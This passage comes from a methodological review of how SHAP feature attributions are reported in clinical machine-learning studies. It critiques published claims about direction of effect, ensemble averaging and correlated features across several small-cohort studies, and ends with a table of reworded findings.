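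Caraker and colleagues' breast cancer figures don't include this second source, because every run used the same patients. They also caution that their accuracy score for the simulated data measures agreement with a target they chose, in which correlated features share the credit equally. Another way of dividing the credit could be just as valid. They averaged signed SHAP values, so the method produces directions, but they evaluated only importance.

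As a simple example, suppose a feature's true slope is 0.1 and the slope estimated from 60 patients has a standard deviation of 0.13 between cohorts. Suppose training randomness adds variation with the same standard deviation, roughly the equal split that Caraker and colleagues found for a single model. A single network then gets the direction of the feature's effect wrong in about 29% of cohorts. Averaging 30 networks lowers this to about 22%, the same as for a plain correlation, and further averaging barely helps.

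Averaging across networks can also hide disagreement about the direction of a feature's effect. If six of ten networks have a slope of +0.3 and four have −0.3, the average slope is +0.06. In a linear model, the rank correlation between the feature and its averaged SHAP values would be +1, and the plot would show a clean rising line. Analysts who average should therefore also report how many of the networks agree on the direction.

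Averaging networks' weights gives less reliable results than averaging their predictions. *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2022) reports tests of weight averaging on tables of health and genetic data. Averaging the weights of a network's last ten saved versions raised consistency from 0.12 to 0.21 on a breast cancer task but lowered it from 0.34 to 0.07 on a task of classifying DNA types. An ordinary ensemble hardly helped in the Durham group's earlier X-ray study, where three networks trained on different subsets and combined by voting had a consistency of 0.34, compared with 0.33 for single networks.

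Their own proposal, the explanation ensemble, trains ten networks together and rewards them for having similar SHAP values. A small extra network, the discriminator, tries to identify which of the ten produced an explanation. The ten networks minimise

$$\text{loss}=\sum_i \text{CE}\big(m_i(x),y\big)-\beta\,\text{CE}\big(D(E_i(x)),i\big)$$

Here CE is cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, $m_i(x)$ is the prediction of network $i$, $y$ is the true outcome, $E_i(x)$ is the explanation, and $D$ is the discriminator's prediction. Because of the minus sign, the networks' loss falls as the discriminator's error rises. The constant $\beta$, set to 0.1, weights the discriminator's error relative to the error in predicting the outcome. The final prediction is the average of the ten networks' predictions.

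| Task | Patients | Consistency: single network | Consistency: explanation ensemble | Performance: single network | Performance: explanation ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant breast tumour | 569 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 91.8% accuracy | 87.4% accuracy |
| Raised long-term blood sugar | 18,844 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 83.1% accuracy | 72.3% accuracy |
| Death in intensive care | 383,220 | 0.02 | 0.10 | AUC 0.78 | AUC 0.77 |

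The explanations became more consistent on every task, but accuracy on the blood sugar task fell by almost 11 percentage points, which is a large drop in a clinical setting. Watson and colleagues describe the drops in accuracy as slight and worth the gain in consistency. They also point out that networks could defeat the discriminator completely by giving every feature the same importance, so rewarding agreement can work against learning anything useful. The loss function also doesn't favour a correct direction of effect over a wrong one that all ten networks share.

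Consistency was also low in the largest dataset, so more patients don't guarantee consistent explanations. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cohort size, because the intensive-care network was also much more complex and processed measurements over time.

Matijevic and Yau also found that feature importance differed greatly between networks trained on a large clinical cohort. They trained networks on bootstrap samples of 4,434 people from the Framingham Heart Study to predict coronary heart disease from six features. Systolic and diastolic blood pressure were the two most important features in one network but ranked at the bottom in some others. The two pressures are closely related, and networks can rely on either of them or on correlated features such as age.

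As a remedy, they tested the penalty described earlier on the Framingham data, on 40,830 heart attack patients and on 9,103 seriously ill hospital patients. The penalty brought predictions closer to the median of the bootstrap networks. In the heart attack data, the average distance from that median fell from 0.059 to 0.019, and the AUC hardly changed.

There is less evidence about explanations. Matijevic and Yau compared the SHAP values of the penalised network with those of an ordinary one. The correlations in the results section are 0.862 for the heart attack data, 0.923 for Framingham and 0.529 for the hospital patients, but the abstract gives 0.894 and 0.965 for the first two. High correlations show that the penalty changed the explanations little. Showing that it made them more stable would have required training the penalised network several times and comparing the SHAP values. The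 correlations also pool all patients and features, so they could stay high even if one minor feature had changed direction.

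## Published claims from small cohorts, examined step by step

Most clinical articles explain one trained model, so a reader has to judge a claimed direction of effect from the plots, the table of patient characteristics and the methods. These are often enough to tell which of the four claims the authors make and whether their data support it.

### A treatment that counts against success "regardless of feature value"

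*A machine learning approach to predict treatment response in myofascial pain patients* (Shabaan, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) pooled six randomised trials with 1,181 patients who had pain in the masseter, the main chewing muscle. Each patient received one of six injections, including Botox, magnesium sulfate and plain saline. The researchers trained a random forest and XGBoost, a form of boosted trees, on 438 patients from one Egyptian hospital, then explained the predictions for 55 other patients from that hospital and 639 from elsewhere.

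They report that Botox made a negative SHAP contribution "regardless of feature value". Botox is a yes/no feature, and its SHAP values can't all have the same sign. In an additive model where Botox changes the output by $\beta$ and a share $p$ of the background set received it, the SHAP values are

$$\phi_{\text{Botox}}=\beta(1-p)\qquad \phi_{\text{no Botox}}=-\beta p$$

If $\beta$ is negative, every patient without Botox gets a positive value. Interactions can make the values vary, but exact marginal values still average zero over the background set. The researchers' plots for two patients fit the expected pattern: the value was −1.24 in log-odds for a patient who received Botox and +0.40 for one who did not. In an additive model, these values would mean that Botox lowers the log-odds by 1.64 and that 24% of the background set received it, compared with an actual share of 20% at the training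 hospital.

The intended claim is probably (b), that the model predicts less success with Botox. The model stores treatment as separate yes/no columns, so to test this on a patient who received magnesium, the analyst has to switch the Botox column from 0 to 1 and the magnesium column from 1 to 0. Changing only the Botox column would create a patient who received both injections.

The patient data support claim (c), since treatment succeeded in 23% of patients who received Botox and 50% of the others. But Shabaan and colleagues also call the injected material "a modifiable and predictable driver of treatment success", which is claim (d). Randomisation would support that claim within a single trial, but the model pools all six trials. In the pooled data, 94% of the Botox patients had received an earlier injection, compared with 9% of the local anaesthetic patients. Randomisation would have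 balanced earlier injections within a trial, so the two groups probably came mostly from different trials. Comparing the treatments within each trial and then combining the differences would give much better evidence for (d).

### An unexpected direction explained afterwards

The most important feature in both models was how wide patients could open their mouths before treatment. A wider opening lowered the predicted chance of success, which Shabaan and colleagues call counterintuitive. They attribute it to a ceiling effect, in which patients who already open their mouths almost normally have little room to improve.

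The definition of success offers a simpler explanation. It required a gain of at least 5 mm in mouth opening, a fall of at least 2 points in pain and a fall of at least 5 points on a quality-of-life questionnaire where higher scores are worse. The median falls in pain and questionnaire score were 7 and 37 points, so nearly everyone met those two conditions. The median gain in mouth opening was 4.5 mm, so success depended mostly on that condition. A patient who started at 30 mm had to reach 35 mm, just below the three-month median of 35.6 mm, while one who started at 32 mm had to reach 37 mm, which is above it. Random measurement error also links a low starting measurement to success, because a patient whose first measurement happened to be too low will tend to show a gain at the second.

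The patient data may even show the opposite. Shabaan and colleagues report median starting openings of 31.2 mm and 30.4 mm. The first is apparently for patients whose treatment succeeded and the second for those whose treatment failed, which would mean the successful patients started with slightly wider openings. The model could still be right among patients who received the same treatment. Dividing each treatment group into thirds by starting opening and comparing their success rates would test this.

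They also treat finding the same direction in the 639 outside patients as strong evidence that the result generalises. But they explained the same two fitted models in both groups, which almost guarantees the same direction. The near-perfect agreement between the two groups' importance rankings (rank correlations of 0.997 and 0.993) has the same cause. Refitting the models on the outside patients would have tested whether the result generalises.

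In the two patient plots, "younger age" contributed +0.20 for one patient and −0.36 for the other. Age may have a curved effect or interact with another feature, so its average direction could be misleading.

*Evaluating clinical and neuroimaging predictors for cognitive-behavioral therapy outcome in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Tochadse, Klawohn and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test whether the direction of a feature's effect comes from the definition of the outcome. The study followed 119 patients and used two definitions of a good outcome. Remission meant a symptom score below 12 after therapy, and response meant a fall of at least 35% from the starting score. Starting severity was among the top features for remission but at the bottom for response. The researchers conclude that the remission model may partly measure how close patients started to the cut-off. A patient who starts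 at 14 needs to improve by only 3 points, and one who starts at 28 needs to improve by 17.

The equivalent test for the jaw study would be to predict mouth opening at three months instead of the gain. If patients who started with wide openings also ended with wide openings, a wide starting opening would not be a bad sign in itself.

A paper can also leave a surprising direction unexplained. *Optimizing In-Hospital Mortality Prediction After Cardiac Surgery* applies SHAP to a neural network and finds unexpected patterns for blood pH and a consciousness score. It describes them as "warranting further investigation" and offers no mechanism, which avoids presenting a possible quirk of the model as a clinical finding.

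### 12,299 records from 81 people

Mercadal-Orfila, Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Monitoring of Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis Users Through Electronic Patient-Reported Outcome Measures*, studied 81 people taking drugs that prevent HIV infection. They trained a random forest to predict engagement, meaning whether people responded to the online questionnaires they received. They interpreted each feature's average signed SHAP value as its predominant direction.

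Regular exercise had an average SHAP value of −0.0075, with positive values in 48.4% of records. Mercadal-Orfila and colleagues conclude that its influence differs between people. They describe being single as more consistent because its SHAP value was positive in 72.6% of records. These percentages may reflect only how common each characteristic is. If being single raised the prediction by the same amount for everyone who is single, they would all get positive values and everyone else would get negative ones. Among people who gave their marital status, 74.3% were single. About 47% of those who answered the exercise question exercised regularly, so even a perfectly consistent positive effect of exercise would give positive values in about half of the records.

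The averages also give an impossible result for diet. Regular and occasional balanced diets had almost the same negative average (−0.0038 and −0.0037). Because 59 of the 60 people who answered this question chose one of the two, each diet would have to lower engagement relative to the other.

As an earlier section showed, a nonzero average usually reflects a mismatch between the explained records and the background set. Here the researchers retrained the final model on an oversampled dataset, made by copying records from the less common class until the two classes were equal in size. If they used this dataset for either the explained records or the background set, but not both, the copying alone could determine the sign of the average.

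The raw data give a clearer result. People who exercised regularly had an average engagement of 0.72, significantly higher than people who exercised occasionally or never. That supports claim (c) within this group, although the p-values are too small because the analysis treats 12,299 records as separate observations. Exercise habits and marital status vary between people and hardly at all between one person's records. With about 152 records per person and a correlation of 0.2 between any two responses from the same person, the data contain about as much information on such a feature as 395 independent records:

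$$\frac{12{,}299}{1+(151.8-1)\times 0.2}\approx 395$$

Results for small subgroups are the least reliable. The finding that women engaged less than men has a p-value below 0.001, but the data include only four women. The model's AUC of about 0.82 may be too high for a similar reason. If cross-validation split records rather than people, the random forest could identify a person in the test data from an unusual combination of age, diet and habits that was also in the training data.

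### Did the model change between bootstrap samples?

Coppola and colleagues report 94–99% direction agreement for children with pneumonia. This agreement is evidence about the training data only if they refitted the SVM for each bootstrap sample. They write that for each sample they "computed SHAP values for the top-performing model", which could mean a refitted SVM or the original one.

Their other figures suggest that something besides the explained children changed between samples. The average size of a feature's SHAP values varied by 12–18%. If the SHAP values were roughly normally distributed, resampling 165 children with a fixed model would make this average vary by only about 6%. It would vary more if the SHAP values were strongly skewed, or if they were calculated with a new random background set each time. The figures therefore suggest, but don't establish, that the model was refitted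 for each sample. The methods could have settled this by stating whether it was.

The patient data directly support the direction claimed for age. Children under five needed oxygen more often than older ones (25 of 89, or 28%, against 17 of 117, or 14.5%), and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 2 to 25 percentage points. Because this is a direct comparison of patients, it would support claim (c) even without a model.

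The claim about platelets has no such support. Coppola and colleagues write that both high and low platelet counts were associated with greater oxygen risk. But doctors usually call a count low when it is under 150,000 per microlitre, and the lowest in the cohort was 195,000, so no child in the study had a low count. An SVM will produce a prediction for such a child, but the data can't show whether it is right.

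The word "risk" also fits this outcome poorly. About 20% of the children already had low blood oxygen on admission, almost the same share as the 20.4% who received oxygen. The model may therefore mostly identify children who already needed oxygen, and the directions of its SHAP attributions may describe those children's condition on arrival.

### A careful report of a doubtful direction

In their study of nurses, Park and colleagues carefully limit their wording to claim (b), writing that larger improvements in staffing "were associated with lower predictions" of change in compassion. They then compare this with the raw correlation between the two changes, which was slightly positive (0.059, p = 0.287). The negative direction appeared only when the models also included the other work environment scores, which had correlations of 0.40 to 0.57 with staffing. They suggest that the negative sign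 may come from adjustment among related scores and not from harm done by better staffing.

The positive direction for participation in hospital affairs is better supported, since it matches a raw correlation of 0.202 (p < 0.001). The study also reports disagreements between models, which would have been hidden if it had shown only one. Changes in work lost to health problems had a negative direction in two models and no direction in the third. Sleep quality had a positive direction in one model and no direction in the other two.

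Because the nurse models predicted poorly, it is fair to ask whether Park and colleagues should have reported directions from them. Tochadse and colleagues had a similar problem, as their best models for remission, with a balanced accuracy of 64–66%, did not pass a test against shuffled outcomes. They still published the SHAP plots, calculated on held-out patients, but labelled them as descriptive and warned readers not to treat the features as meaningful predictors. A plain comparison that didn't use the models showed that patients who did not reach remission had started with more severe symptoms, so the models' failure doesn't weaken that finding.

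### Two small neural networks

One of the neural networks in the pneumonia study reached an AUC of only 0.64 with 206 children. Other groups with even fewer patients have chosen a neural network as their final model.

Xiang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *A deep learning model for automated assessment of neonates at risk*, filmed 114 newborns placed on their mothers' chests after birth. Many newborns can crawl to the breast and suckle without help. One network recognised 30 behaviours in the videos. A second network combined 75 measurements of these behaviours with 65 clinical variables to grade each baby from 0 (reached the nipple and suckled) to 4 (did not crawl). The researchers trained the second network on 94 babies and tested it on 20. With 140 inputs and five output grades, even a network with no hidden layer would have 705 adjustable parameters.

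They use SHAP to report that earlier hand-to-mouth activity was associated with better crawling, and that a shorter time between the mother's dose of pethidine (an opioid painkiller) and the birth was associated with poorer crawling. The phrase "associated with" makes these claims about the babies, which is claim (c).

A network with five outputs gives each feature five SHAP values per baby, one for each grade. On the probability scale these add up to zero, because the five probabilities always sum to 1. A feature that raises the probability of grade 4 must lower the probability of at least one other grade, so a sign means nothing until the reader knows which grade it refers to. One solution is to explain the expected grade, the average of the grades weighted by their probabilities. Its SHAP value is

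$$\phi_{\text{expected grade}}=\sum_{k=0}^{4}k\,\phi^{(k)}$$

where $\phi^{(k)}$ is the feature's SHAP value for the probability of grade $k$. Suppose the values for grades 0 to 4 are −0.10, −0.02, 0, +0.04 and +0.08. The feature then raises the expected grade by 0.42, towards poorer crawling.

The first direction may partly result from when the recordings ended. Recording stopped when the baby first suckled, so a late first hand-to-mouth movement could appear only in a baby who took a long time to suckle, and these babies tend to be the poorer crawlers. Xiang and colleagues recognise that the varying length of the recordings affects their counts and durations, and it also affects the times of first occurrence. Comparing all babies over the same opening period, such as the first 20 minutes, would reduce the problem.

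The pethidine result is medically plausible because the drug reaches the baby before birth. But a short interval between dose and birth can also mean a fast labour, which may affect the baby in other ways. A mother who received no pethidine has no interval, so the direction of the attributed effect also depends on the number used to fill in the missing value.

Choosing the leading features from 140 candidates also risks selecting chance correlations. If all 140 were unrelated to crawling and independent of one another, the strongest would still typically have a correlation of about 0.29 with the outcome among 94 babies. Xiang and colleagues used SHAP values to reduce the number of features and describe the selection as non-nested, meaning that they did not repeat it within each round of training and testing. They call their results preliminary and ask for external validation with a nested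 analysis planned in advance.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and external validation of a machine learning model*, used more patients and far fewer inputs. They trained a network to recognise gangrene using 282 patients with an inflamed gallbladder, 60 of whom had gangrene. It had one hidden layer of 100 units and, if its inputs were the five core predictors in the abstract, 701 parameters. It reached an AUC of 0.867 on 90 patients from another hospital.

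They describe their SHAP methods clearly. They used Kernel SHAP on the probability scale, with all the training patients as the background set, and explained the predictions for the validation patients. But their definition of a SHAP value refers to a feature's effect "on the outcome", not on the prediction.

For claim (c), their table of patient characteristics is better evidence than any SHAP plot. All five predictors were higher in patients with gangrene (p < 0.001), and they also differed between the two groups at the second hospital. (The table gives a median gallbladder wall thickness of 0.03 cm in patients without gangrene, which is probably ten times too small. A threshold read from a plot in those units would be wrong by the same factor.)

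Claim (b) is harder to test because two of the five predictors, the percentage of white blood cells that are neutrophils and the ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes, contain almost the same information. Neutrophils and lymphocytes make up more than 90% of white blood cells in most patients, so either measurement nearly determines the other. Ren and colleagues removed one feature from each pair with a Pearson correlation of at least 0.7, but both of these remained. Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line fits, and this relationship is strongly curved. The median neutrophil percentage was 69% without gangrene and 88% with it, while the ratio rose from about 3 to 14. A rank correlation would probably have detected the overlap.

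If an ICE curve raises neutrophils from 69% to 88% while holding the neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio at 3, lymphocytes would have to be 29% of white blood cells, for an impossible total of 117%. The analyst should treat the two features as a group, as with the leg scores in the ALS study. The pneumonia study has the same problem because both measurements are among its leading features.

A reader also needs to know which model the plots explain. In the brain-bleeding study described at the start, Liu and colleagues write that they applied SHAP to the neural network, but the caption under the plots names a gradient boosting model (GBM). The direction of a feature's effect could differ between the two models.

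### Wording the same result

*Glial biomarkers improve classification of cognitive impairment* correctly explains that a positive SHAP value raises the probability of "being classified as impaired", but changes the claim in the same sentence by calling a negative value protective.

Yang and Liu (2026), in *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, recommend reporting bootstrap intervals for SHAP values, checking whether explanations recur across folds, and grouping correlated features. They also suggest sentences of the form "if this ratio had been lower, the predicted risk would fall by so much". This wording states claim (b) well if it keeps the word "predicted". But they call these statements actionable, and a doctor could easily take one as advice to lower the ratio.

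The table shows reworded results from the studies above. The weak versions condense or exaggerate the published wording, and N and M are placeholders for numbers the researchers would fill in.

| Result | Weak wording | Supportable wording | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botox | Botox had a negative effect regardless of its value. | The model predicted less success when we changed a patient's treatment to Botox, in N of 55 patients. | The treatment it replaced, the output scale, and success rates within each trial |
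| Mouth opening | Patients with wider openings respond worse because of a ceiling effect. | Predicted success fell as starting opening rose. Success required a gain of 5 mm. | Success rates by starting opening within each treatment, and the same analysis for opening at three months |
| Exercise and engagement | Exercise had a slightly negative influence that varied between people. | People who exercised regularly responded to more questionnaires. | The number of people in each group, and an interval that allows for repeated records |
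| C-reactive protein and oxygen | C-reactive protein is a robust risk factor, with over 90% agreement. | The predicted need for oxygen rose with C-reactive protein in N of M refitted models. | Which steps each refit repeated, the number of seeds, and levels in children with and without oxygen |
| Staffing and compassion | Better staffing reduces nurses' compassion. | Larger improvements in staffing went with lower predictions when the other work scores were in the model. | The raw correlation of +0.059, and the models' poor performance on held-out nurses |
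| Pethidine and crawling | Pethidine shortly before birth impairs crawling. | In this cohort, babies who crawled poorly had shorter intervals between pethidine and birth (medians N and M). | The value used for mothers without pethidine, the length of labour, and the number of features considered |
| Neutrophils and gangrene | Neutrophil percentage and the neutrophil ratio each raise the risk of gangrene. | The predicted probability of gangrene rose when both neutrophil measurements rose together. | The rank correlation between the two, their combined SHAP values, and medians by outcome |
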